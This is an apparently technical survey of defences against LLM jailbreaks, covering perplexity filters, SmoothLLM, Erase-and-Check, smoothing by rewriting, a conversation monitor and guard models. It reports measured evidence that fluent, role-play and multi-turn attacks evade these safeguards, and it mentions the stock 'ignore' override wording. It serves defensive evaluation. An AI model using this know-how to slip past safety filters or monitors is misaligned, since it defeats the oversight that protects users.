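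On some models, fluent attacks can still succeed less often than attacks that use improbable text. On an unfiltered Llama-2-7B, word replacement succeeded on 10.7% of requests and GCG on 32.7%. LatentBreak also needs access to the target model's internal activity, which an attacker does not have for a commercial chatbot. The early argument holds for some attacks on some models, but a developer cannot rely on it as a general limit.

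### Why moving the threshold does not help

Even a partial overlap between the score distributions of fluent attacks and harmless inputs limits how well any threshold can separate them. If histograms of the two distributions, each with a total area of 1, share 80% of their area, no threshold can give a detection rate more than 20 percentage points above the false positive rate.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, built a test in which the perplexities of attacks and harmless prompts overlapped almost completely. They collected 1,012 suffix attacks from five families, most of them fluent, and picked 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of three fluent families. On all six models they tried, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUC within 0.04 of 0.5, the value for random scoring. Because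 they matched the prompts deliberately, the result does not show how common such overlap is in real traffic. Overlap can also occur without matching, as in the 2026 tests by Pratap and colleagues, where a perplexity filter raised no alarms in 3,000 records.

Windowed filters did somewhat better on the matched prompts. The best one had an F1 score of 0.74 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.67 for flagging every prompt. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are genuine. Alshaalan and Rodrigues reached 0.82 with a method that looks for a lasting rise in the model's uncertainty about the next token. This method looks for the point where a suffix begins, so it may not help against an attack that rewords the whole request.

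The underlying difficulty is that perplexity is suited to a different question. Suppose a filter had to decide whether a string of *t* tokens was random or came from the scoring model itself. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, a random process produces any given string with probability (1/*V*)ᵗ. The scoring model produces it with probability (1/PPL)ᵗ, which follows from the definition of perplexity. The ratio of the two is

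(1/PPL)ᵗ / (1/*V*)ᵗ = (*V*/PPL)ᵗ

For strings of a given length, this likelihood ratio depends only on perplexity. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, no test can separate two such sources better than a threshold on this ratio. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) accordingly describes perplexity as the optimal statistic for this task. But a language model could plausibly have written a fluent attack, and often did, so perplexity does not distinguish the attack from a harmless request in the same style.

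### Code, links and mathematics

A developer might still accept more false alarms to catch some of the less polished rewrites. The number of false alarms depends on what users send. Shi and colleagues note that code, web links and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so there may be no single threshold and window length that suits every topic. A link often contains a randomly generated identifier, which a model cannot predict. Names in code and symbols in formulas can be nearly as hard to predict. Alon and Kamfonas also found high scores for misspelt English, non-English words, and single words or short phrases. A GPT-2 filter with their threshold of 1,000 would block the harmless sentence about the film because of one doubled letter.

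Long documents make the problem worse for a windowed filter, because a single strange window triggers it. Suppose each ten-token window of harmless text has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold. A 5,000-token document contains 500 separate windows, so if these were independent, the filter would flag about 39% of such documents (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Strange passages tend to cluster in real documents, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it would still rise with length. A threshold chosen on short chat prompts may therefore be unusable for a software agent that reads web pages and source files. Raising the threshold to let those through also lets attackers use stranger text without being flagged.

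### What the filter still does well

A perplexity filter remains very effective against GCG prompts that nobody has adapted to evade it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* reports almost perfect separation between real chatbot queries and 128 strings made by a method based on GCG. The strings were fingerprints, secret inputs that a model's owner can use to show that someone has copied the model, but they look like the same kind of gibberish as GCG attacks. The filter can also add very little computation, because a language model already computes the probabilities the filter needs.

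A perplexity filter works best alongside a defence that examines something other than fluency. Li and Liu added Llama Guard 3, a guard model, to check the target models' responses. Llama Guard 3 alone reduced GCG's success over eight tries from 64.7% to 8.5%, and the fluent suffixes' success from 76.9% to 17.5%. Adding the perplexity filter reduced GCG's success to 1.0% or less, but the fluent suffixes still succeeded on at least 16.6% of requests.

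## Defences that assume an attack is a fragile or removable piece of the prompt

GCG prompts have two weaknesses besides their strangeness. Changing a few characters of the suffix usually stops the attack from working, and deleting the suffix leaves a plain harmful request that a filter can recognise. Several defences exploit these weaknesses, some with a mathematical guarantee. Each guarantee assumes that the attack has the relevant weakness, so even a correct guarantee may offer no protection against a fluent request that lacks it.

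### Voting over altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, introduced one of the best-known defences of this kind. It works in four steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt, for example ten.
2. In each copy, replace a fixed percentage of the characters, picked at random, with random characters.
3. Have the language model answer every copy, and have a checking program label each answer as a jailbreak or as safe.
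4. Take a majority vote, with a tie counting as safe, and return one of the answers from the winning side.

Let *α* be the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies fail, which has probability

P(success) = Σ C(*N*, *t*) *α*ᵗ(1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where the sum runs from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*, and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. For ten copies the formula gives:

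| Copies in which noise breaks the attack (*α*) | Chance that the vote succeeds |
|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 95% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

Voting makes the more common outcome much more likely, so it helps a great deal when noise breaks the attack in most copies. If noise breaks the attack in only 10% of copies, voting works less well than answering a single altered copy.

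To calculate *α*, Robey and colleagues assumed that every attack suffix has a breaking point *k*. The attack fails if at least *k* characters of the suffix change, and works otherwise. Suppose the prompt has *m* characters, *m*ₛ of them in the suffix, and the defence alters *M* characters. Ignoring the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character,

*α* = Σ C(*m*ₛ, *i*) C(*m* − *m*ₛ, *M* − *i*) / C(*m*, *M*)

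where the sum runs over every *i* from *k* up to *M* or *m*ₛ, whichever is smaller. This is the chance that at least *k* of the altered characters fall in the suffix.

The GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, with 95 in the suffix. Altering 10% of such a prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If the breaking point is 5, *α* is about 99% and the vote almost never fails, but if it is 12, *α* is about 9% and the vote almost never succeeds. If it is 17 or more, *α* is zero because the defence changes only 16 characters.

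A role-play prompt usually remains intelligible with a tenth of its letters wrong, and the attack is spread through its whole text. The defence may therefore alter far too few characters to break the attack, if altering characters can break it at all. Altering more does not solve this, because it makes harmless prompts unreadable too. With only 5% of characters altered and 20 copies of each prompt, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning already fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

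SmoothLLM worked very well on the attacks it was designed to stop. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and on 51% against Llama 2. With random replacement and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. GCG suffixes optimised against a stand-in for the defence did no better than ordinary ones. PAIR, which produces fluent rewrites, was harder to stop. Its success rate halved on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Noise can therefore break some fluent attacks, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

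### Guarantees with weaker conditions

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really have a sharp breaking point. They altered GCG and PAIR prompts for two models with 7 billion parameters. Success fell gradually as the number of changes grew, and did not drop to zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacement, the success rate after *k* changes was roughly

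0.292e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

They therefore proposed a looser condition that allows a copy with at least *k* changed suffix characters to jailbreak the model with a probability of up to *ε*. This multiplies the earlier value of *α* by 1 − *ε*. On the fitted curve, the attack still succeeds about 4.4% of the time after six changes, so a developer who accepts *ε* = 5% could use *k* = 6.

The looser condition is more realistic, but its numbers come from a sample of attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR needs a higher *k* than GCG for the same *ε*, so a developer who fitted the curve only to GCG would overestimate the protection against PAIR.

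As with repeated attempts, an average can hide differences between prompts. If every prompt survives the noise 5% of the time, a vote over ten copies will stop nearly all of them. If one prompt in 20 survives every time and the rest never do, the average is still 5%, but the vote will never stop that one prompt.

Guarantees from 2026 have conditions of the same kind. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step, which corrects or paraphrases each altered copy before the model answers it. Their theorem covers any defence that votes over altered copies. If *α* is the chance that the model refuses one copy, the defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − *δ* whenever

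*α* ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/*δ*)/2*N*)

For a 99% chance of success, the model must therefore refuse 98% of copies if there are ten, or 65% if there are a hundred. The requirement never drops below half, however many copies the defence makes. Only experiments can show whether the model refuses that many copies of a fluent attack. Lin and colleagues report better results than earlier defences against both gibberish and fluent attacks, but those results come from ordinary tests, and the theorem does not strengthen them.

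*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) offers another guarantee, which covers attackers who change at most a fixed number of tokens in the part of the prompt that carries its meaning and leave the structural tokens alone. It doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request, because that breaks both conditions.

### Deleting the end of the prompt

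Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed Erase-and-Check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. The defence relies on being able to remove the attack. It deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of *d* tokens. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the defence blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

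Suppose an attacker adds a suffix *a* of at most *d* tokens to a harmful request *P*. One of the shortened versions is then exactly *P*, so the defence blocks the attack whenever the filter would have flagged *P* on its own. Averaged over a collection of harmful requests, this gives the theorem

E[*EC*(*P* + *a*)] ≥ E[*F*(*P*)] for every suffix *a* of at most *d* tokens

where *F* is 1 if the filter flags its input and 0 if it does not, and *EC* is the same for the whole defence.

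The result holds for every suffix of that length, including undiscovered ones. Kumar and colleagues could therefore calculate a guaranteed detection rate by testing the filter on plain requests from AdvBench, without running any attacks. Llama 2, prompted to act as the filter, flagged 92% of them. A small classifier trained on 400 of the requests flagged all of the other 120.

Suppose the attacker rewrites *P* as a fluent story, *P*′. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the defence will detect *P*′ at least as often as the filter does. If the filter flags 92% of plain requests and a hypothetical 10% of fluent rewrites, the guaranteed rate for the rewrites is 10%. The 92% depends on AdvBench's plain wording as much as on the defence. Kumar and colleagues left for future work attacks that change the harmful request itself.

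Versions of the defence that handle text inserted elsewhere need many more checks. The faster filter took an average of 28 seconds per prompt to cover six tokens scattered anywhere in it. Extra checks also give the filter more chances to flag something harmless. The Llama 2 version passed at least 97% of safe prompts when it erased up to 30 tokens from the end, but those were short prompts written by ChatGPT, such as a request to describe Marie Curie's life.

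### Rewriting or restoring the prompt

A gentler approach is to reword the prompt or split it into different tokens, in the hope of disrupting the attack. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested both. To reword the prompt, a language model paraphrases it before the target model answers. Splitting the text differently rests on the hypothesis that attacks exploit particular combinations of tokens.

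*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) combines rewriting with voting. The model rewrites each copy of the prompt in one of seven ways, such as summarising it, translating it or correcting its spelling. A small network, trained partly on GCG and PAIR attacks, chooses the method for each prompt. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna for 50 AdvBench requests. The ready-made attacks all worked on the undefended model, while the adaptive ones ran directly against each defence.

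| Defence | GCG, ready-made | PAIR, ready-made | AutoDAN, ready-made | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 90% |
| Paraphrase | 20% | 36% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| SmoothLLM | 0% | 46% | 56% | 48% | 56% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 2% | 20% | 26% | 34% | 42% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 28% | 60% |

A developer who tested only GCG would rate SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check as perfect. Every defence did worse on the fluent attacks, although Erase-and-Check still stopped most of the ready-made ones, probably because its filter detected the harmful request within the longer text. The theorem neither requires nor rules out such detection. Erase-and-Check also reduced Vicuna's score for following ordinary instructions from 46.8% to 22.9%.

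The results for ready-made prompts also understate the danger, as static tests tend to. AutoDAN's ready-made prompts got past Erase-and-Check on only 2% of requests, but the attack succeeded on 60% when it ran directly against the defence.

Rewriting has to preserve the meaning of harmless requests. A fluent attack works through its meaning, so a faithful rewrite tends to preserve the attack too. Results for single methods are consistent with this. Correcting the spelling of PAIR prompts changes little, and 52% of them still worked on Vicuna afterwards. Summarising them, which can remove the fictional setting and leave the bare request, reduced this to 28%. But summarising also loses details that ordinary users care about, and the score for following instructions fell to 29.1%.

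Self-denoised smoothing has the same difficulty. It hides random words in each copy of the prompt, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote on the restored versions (Ji, Hou et al., 2024, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*). With 30% of the words hidden, the defended model refused every ready-made GCG prompt and 86% of the PAIR prompts. When PAIR attacked the defended model directly, the refusal rate fell to 68%, compared with 28% without the defence.

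This defence guarantees that programs classifying film reviews or news stories will give the same answer when an attacker replaces a limited share of the words. The paper claims no such guarantee for jailbreaks.

### Writing down the assumption and testing it

The 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues tested these assumptions directly. For each of six defences, the team wrote down the condition an attack must meet for the defence to work, taking it from the paper's theorem where there was one and otherwise inferring it from the design. They then asked whether a fluent attack could meet the condition, and predicted the results if it did not. They fixed these predictions before looking at the data, which made it harder to fit an explanation to the results afterwards.

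| Defence | What it requires of an attack | Predicted result if this fails |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | A few changed characters break it | Success no lower than with no defence |
| Erase-and-Check | Deleting the end exposes a plain harmful request | The same success however much the defence deletes |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Filling the gaps removes it | Success depends on the model's own readiness to refuse |
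| Semantic Smoothing | Faithful rewrites break it | Success no lower than with no defence |
| Perplexity filter | It is improbable text | Almost no detections at any threshold |
| Conversation monitor | Its messages score as more harmful than ordinary ones | Alarms are rare, late or no better than chance |

The audit produced 13,800 records but fewer independent observations. For example, the 3,000 records for the perplexity filter come from 600 conversations, each scored at five thresholds. The table shows how often the 100 single-message attacks succeeded on each model.

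| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-denoised | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
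| Mean | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% | 11.5% |

Four models refused everything with no defence, so only Granite and Phi-4 could show an improvement. The mean attack success rate on these two was 40% undefended and between 31.5% and 47.3% with a defence. SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check had reduced GCG's success rate to near zero, but no defence came close to that here. An attacker who adapted the prompts to each defence would probably succeed more often.

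### Results for each defence

Under SmoothLLM, Phi-4's attack success rate rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random characters disturb the wording that triggers the model's refusals. Voting could also raise the rate, even if the noise has no effect, because a model that complies with 70% of a prompt's copies on average will return a harmful answer about 85% of the time after the vote. Mislabelled answers may have contributed too. Robey and colleagues found that heavily garbled prompts often drew a reply saying that the question made no sense, which several automated judges count as a jailbreak.

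The rise may also be due to chance. Its p-value is about 0.03, so a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if SmoothLLM had no effect. The audit made 30 such comparisons and did not adjust for their number.

Two other results in the table suggest that the measurements are noisy. Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, and DeepSeek's rose from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check. The perplexity filter only blocks or passes prompts, as does Erase-and-Check in its original design, and a defence of this kind cannot make a model answer something it would have refused. Something else, such as variation between runs or errors in judging, probably caused the increases. The audit is therefore good evidence that SmoothLLM failed to stop fluent attacks, but weak evidence that it made Phi-4 less safe.

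The guard model Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. Three people checked a subset of its labels, but the audit gives no error rate. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared earlier versions with human labels. The first Llama Guard missed 60.9% of jailbreaks. The second missed 10.9% and wrongly counted 13.2% of the other answers as jailbreaks. Version 3 may be more accurate, but even modest error rates could account for differences of two or three points between the means.

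The mean success rate against Erase-and-Check was 13.16% whether the defence could delete 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The 50% limit averaged 198 tokens. The filter also classified every version of a given prompt the same way, with all versions safe in 84.3% of records and all unsafe in the other 15.7%. This is what one would expect if the prompts had no removable part hiding a plain request.

The success rate is harder to interpret. The audit counts 91 successful jailbreaks among prompts for which the filter called every version unsafe. The original rule blocks a prompt if even one version is called unsafe, so the audit seems to have applied the defence differently. Blocking those prompts would have lowered the success rate to about 8%.

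Self-denoised smoothing fits the predictions least well. It cut Granite's rate from 56% to 28%, a statistically significant fall. Pratap and colleagues suggest that hiding words sometimes removed enough of the role-play to help this model refuse. Phi-4's rate rose from 24% to 36%, but not significantly. The published rates exclude 43 of the 600 runs, which ended in errors.

Semantic Smoothing produced higher rates on both vulnerable models, as predicted. The perplexity score flagged nothing, so all 346 successful jailbreaks passed. However, a separate check on token ratios filtered out 803 of the 3,000 records, which may explain part of the lower success rate with this defence.

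The audit measured false alarms only for the monitor, so its results cannot show whether any small gain in safety from the other defences would outweigh the burden on ordinary users.

### A monitor for whole conversations

The sixth defence watches for attacks that spread a harmful goal over several messages, each of which looks innocent. The published method checks the conversation after every message, but does not specify how to combine the evidence over time. Pratap and colleagues chose a standard rule called CUSUM. Each message gets a score ℓ, which is positive if the message looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation. The monitor keeps a running total

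*G*ᵢ = max(0, *G*ᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. A theorem from 1971 shows that, for a given rate of false alarms, this rule is close to the fastest possible way to detect a change in the worst case. The theorem requires the scores to average below zero in harmless conversation and above zero once an attack begins. If every message in an attack looks harmless, the total never builds up.

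The team ran 6,000 four-turn conversations, and 2,526 (42.1%) ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of these (12.1%) and in 523 of the other 3,474 (15.1%), so an alarm was slightly less likely when the attack succeeded. The audit counts the 523 as false alarms, but these conversations appear to have been attempted attacks too, so the 15.1% is not a false positive rate for ordinary users.

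The monitor's developers had reported a defence success rate of 93%, far above 12.1%, but their figure comes from a different set of attacks and may not measure quite the same thing. The audit also used a different stopping rule. It added up scores for single messages, whereas the published method judges the conversation as a whole, and in these attacks the harm lies in how the messages combine. The audit scored half of the records with a keyword scorer and half with a language model, and reports only the pooled result. The 12.1% therefore shows that this version of the monitor failed, but not how well the original would have done.

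The four models that had refused all 100 single-message attacks were still vulnerable in conversation. Even with the monitor running, DeepSeek gave way in 75.7% of conversations, Qwen in 34.9%, Gemma in 21.0% and OLMo in 5.0%.

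## Guard models trained on published attacks

Perplexity filters and voting schemes look for a property that their designers chose in advance, whereas a guard model learns from labelled examples what an attack looks like. In principle, it can therefore recognise fluent attacks too, but most of the examples come from attacks already collected. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, for instance, describes Prompt Guard 2, a detector of injections and jailbreaks, as "trained on a large corpus of known vulnerabilities". Attackers who search for a way past a particular detector often find one, but a guard model can also miss an attack that wasn't designed to evade it, because nothing in its training data resembled that attack.

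### From a collection of attacks to a filter

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, describe the whole process for detectors of prompt injection:

1. Collect labelled examples. They used 18,363 injections, about half of them from three public collections, and 16,637 harmless prompts, most of which a language model had paraphrased from public collections of questions and instructions.
2. Divide the examples into a training set of about 27,000, a validation set of 4,000 and a test set of 4,000.
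3. Fine-tune a small language model on the training set, so that it gives each text a probability *p* of being an injection.
4. Try thresholds from 0 to 1 on the validation set and keep the one with the highest F1.

If a detector catches TP attacks, misses FN and wrongly flags FP harmless inputs, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A perfect detector scores 1, and one that catches nothing scores 0.

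The usual training loss for one example is −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], where *y* is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless prompt, and *p* is the model's estimated probability that the prompt is an attack. The loss falls as *p* approaches *y*, regardless of which feature of the text caused the change. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Reconstructed* that any rule that separates the two classes in the training data is sufficient.

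Shire and Kim's best detector scored an F1 of 0.988 on the test set and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts there. But the choice of threshold was arbitrary. F1 hardly changed over a wide range of thresholds, so five training runs that differed only in their random seed led to thresholds between 0.01 and 0.904.

### Learning the collection instead of the intent

Published injections often tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, so in the training data the word "ignore" is a good sign of an attack. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found that a detector from the company Protect AI relied too heavily on the word and flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. They then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing words that are common in injections. Four openly available detectors each classified fewer than 60% of them as harmless.

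More recent guard models can still depend on particular phrases. Lek and colleagues give an example in which moving the words "credit card details" within a prompt could reverse a guard model's verdict.

Shire and Kim tested their detectors on 872 harmless prompts, chosen from public collections because they concerned subjects such as security or prompt design. The detector with the F1 of 0.988 flagged 31% of them, which suggests that it was responding to topic or style. This figure does not estimate false alarms in ordinary use, since few users write mainly about such subjects. A higher threshold would not have solved the problem. On a larger set that included these prompts, about a third of the scores in one training run were 0.9 or more. None of the three types of detector in the study could keep F1 at 0.95 while flagging fewer than 10% of the 872 prompts, at any threshold.

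Reliance on familiar wording can also make a detector miss attacks. Another of Shire and Kim's detectors, based on the smaller model DistilBERT, caught over 99% of new injections written in medical, legal or financial vocabulary, but only 43.5% of those written in programming vocabulary.

A detector may even learn to recognise which collection a prompt came from. In Fomin's pooled data, 11 of the 17 collections contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so knowing the source was often enough to know the label. A classifier given a language model's internal activity identified the right collection 96.6% of the time. A detector could therefore score well by treating anything formatted like an email from the Enron archive as harmless.

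Among the 50 most important features, Fomin found 14 whose usefulness depended on particular collections. Removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features made up for the loss. Fomin therefore does not claim that these 14 features explain why the detectors do worse on unfamiliar collections.

### How test prompts reach the training data

A score is even less informative if the detector saw the test prompts during training. The simplest way this can happen is for a developer to train on a collection that others use as a test. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists among its training data a public set of classified jailbreaks and a copy of XSTest, which researchers use to check whether systems refuse harmless requests. The detector's results on either would partly reflect memorisation of the prompts.

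Collections also share items. JBB-Behaviors, the set of requests in JailbreakBench, combines original items with others from AdvBench and HarmBench, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). A developer who trains on AdvBench may therefore train on part of JBB-Behaviors without knowing it.

If a developer paraphrases each attack several times and then splits the data at random, near copies end up in both the training and test sets. Shire and Kim avoided this by keeping each original and its paraphrases in the same set. Even so, their best detector scored 0.997 on test examples generated from templates and 0.983 on the rest, because the template examples were more uniform.

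Removing duplicates does not make a test independent. Fomin found many harmless prompts that appeared in more than one collection but no duplicated attacks, and the detectors still did worse on collections they had not trained on. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, which removes duplicates, sets the detection threshold for a low false positive rate, and then withholds each collection in turn to test whether that threshold still works.

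### Ten guard models on newly written prompts

In November 2025, Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compared ten openly available guard models on public and newly written prompts. The models came from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI, with a community version of Llama Guard counted as the work of a seventh organisation.

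Of the 1,445 test prompts, 1,300 came from public sources. These were mainly jailbreaks from the web, plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and most of them presented a request as academic research, company business or a customer's problem. (The paper's list of sources adds up to 1,545, but its results tables agree with 1,445.)

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. The much-quoted drop of 57.2 is for this one model and is in percentage points, equivalent to a relative drop of 63%.

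Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B had the best scores on the new prompts, at 49.7% and 51.0%, and lost only 6.5 and 9.9 points respectively. But random guessing would score about 50% on both sets. Both models also failed to pass more than a third of the harmless prompts. Granite's score is partly due to the 11.1% of cases in which it replied to the prompt instead of classifying it.

Accuracy includes correct decisions on harmless prompts as well as attacks, and about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. Young does not report detection rates separately for the two sets, but the published totals are enough to estimate them. The table gives ranges because it is unclear how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model got right.

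| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Attacks detected, public | Attacks detected, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
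| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The different mix of harmless prompts and attacks in the two sets accounts for almost all of Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point fall in accuracy. The model let through nearly every harmless prompt and detected about a fifth of the attacks in both sets, so it scored worse on the set with fewer harmless prompts. The mix accounts for almost none of Qwen3Guard's fall, because its detection rate dropped by 53 to 62 points.

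### Leakage, difficulty or a different task

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have trained on the public prompts, but says the study cannot prove it. Such leakage alone is a poor explanation of the general pattern. Across all ten models, the error rate was about 55% on the two public collections of jailbreaks and between 9% and 28% on the JailbreakBench categories. All of these prompts were public, so something else must have made the JailbreakBench requests easier. The obvious explanation is that they ask for harmful things openly.

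The new prompts were both unseen and different in kind. One is a question about how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. Another is from a customer who missed the return deadline because of a death in the family and wants a refund. Young labels both as attacks. A company might want its customer-service chatbot to refuse the refund, but a guard model that looks for content such as weapons or fraud should not be expected to flag the message. The prompts labelled harmful also seem to include a question about which household chemicals never to mix.

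The two annotators labelled the new prompts independently and agreed very closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so careless labelling is probably not the problem. They may still have applied a different standard from the guard model's. The 33.8% combines real misses with cases in which Qwen3Guard reasonably disagreed with the label, and the published results do not give the proportions.

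Chance is not a plausible explanation either, since the margin of error on 145 prompts is about eight points. But Young wrote the prompts for the study and acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. To isolate the effect of leakage, a tester could write new requests as blunt as those in JailbreakBench. If Qwen3Guard detected 90% of those too, memorisation would not explain its high public score.

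### A perfect score and a zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger contrast for Protect AI's detector, which scored an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts written by a language model and 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JBB-Behaviors. The researchers consider this evidence of memorisation, because the 50 prompts probably resemble published attacks, whereas they describe JBB-Behaviors as unseen. They did not measure how much the 50 prompts overlapped with the detector's training data.

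The two sets test different abilities. The 50 prompts included injections and jailbreaks, whereas JBB-Behaviors consists of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on the same topics, without injected instructions or jailbreaks. One harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its harmless partner asks about businesses that have misused donations. Protect AI built its detector to find injections and warns that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". A plain request for help with fraud is neither an injection nor a jailbreak, so the detector was arguably right to let it through.

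Other results support this explanation. In Fomin's tests, the same detector caught none of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench but 73.6% of jailbreaks, presumably because many jailbreaks contain commands like those in injections. Shire and Kim measured an F1 of 0.90 for the detector on their injections. These results show that it recognises more than what it has memorised. But it has a serious weakness closer to its intended use. In Fomin's tests, it caught only 8% of injections hidden in material such as emails and tables.

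The F1 of zero must come from one fixed threshold, at which the detector flagged no harmful requests and one harmless one. Neves and colleagues present it as the highest F1 at any threshold, but a threshold low enough to flag all 200 prompts would catch all 100 attacks with 100 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 200/300, or 0.667.

By the same standard, GuardNet's own result on JBB-Behaviors is weak. Its best F1 was 0.714, only slightly above the score for flagging everything, and at that threshold it flagged 53% of the harmless requests. On the 50 prompts, its F1 was 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and reached 0.92 only after the team raised the threshold to 0.65.

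### Tests that stop after one message

A collection can also be too narrow because every attack in it fits into a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI studied this problem by testing four defences that developers had trained into the model Llama 3 8B. None used a separate guard model, but, as with guard models, the evidence for them was low success rates for published attacks.

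The team took 240 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran six automated attacks, each using one message. It also hired experienced testers, who could talk to the model for up to 30 minutes per attempt. Up to three testers worked on each request, and other people and a language model checked the apparent successes. In the table, the automated attacks count as successful on a request if any of the six worked.

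| Defence | Automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0%, in its developers' own tests | 70.4% |

The testers saw the model's replies and could change their approach, but had no access to its internal workings. The team published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts. About 92% of the successes on HarmBench took more than one message.

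Unlike the automated attacks, the human testers could send many messages, and several of them could try the same request. Li and colleagues therefore warn against reading the comparison as a measure of how much better people are than programs. It does show that a defence can hold six automated attacks to near-zero success while people using an ordinary chat window have a success rate above 50%. The automated results also did not rank the defences reliably, since Cygnet had the best automated score but the testers broke it more often than RR.

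In a more recent audit by Pratap and colleagues (2026), some four-message conversations succeeded against each of the four models that had refused every single-message jailbreak, even though no human attacker was involved. The conversations also differed from the single messages in content, so length may not account for the whole difference in success.

### How far varied training helps

Developers can respond to these failures by adding the missing kinds of attack to the training data. GuardNet's development gives some evidence that this works. The first version scored an F1 of 0.46 on a collection it had not trained on. After the team added data covering more languages and more types of attack, the score rose to 0.87 with the same network architecture. Changing the training method to discourage memorisation, without new data, raised F1 by only 0.05. When the team later had to remove collections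 with restrictive licences, F1 fell by about 0.16, and longer training recovered almost none of the loss.

Lek and colleagues changed what the guard model has to learn. Their guard model, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how well each label explains the text, and computes

*s* = log *p*(text | unsafe) − log *p*(text | safe)

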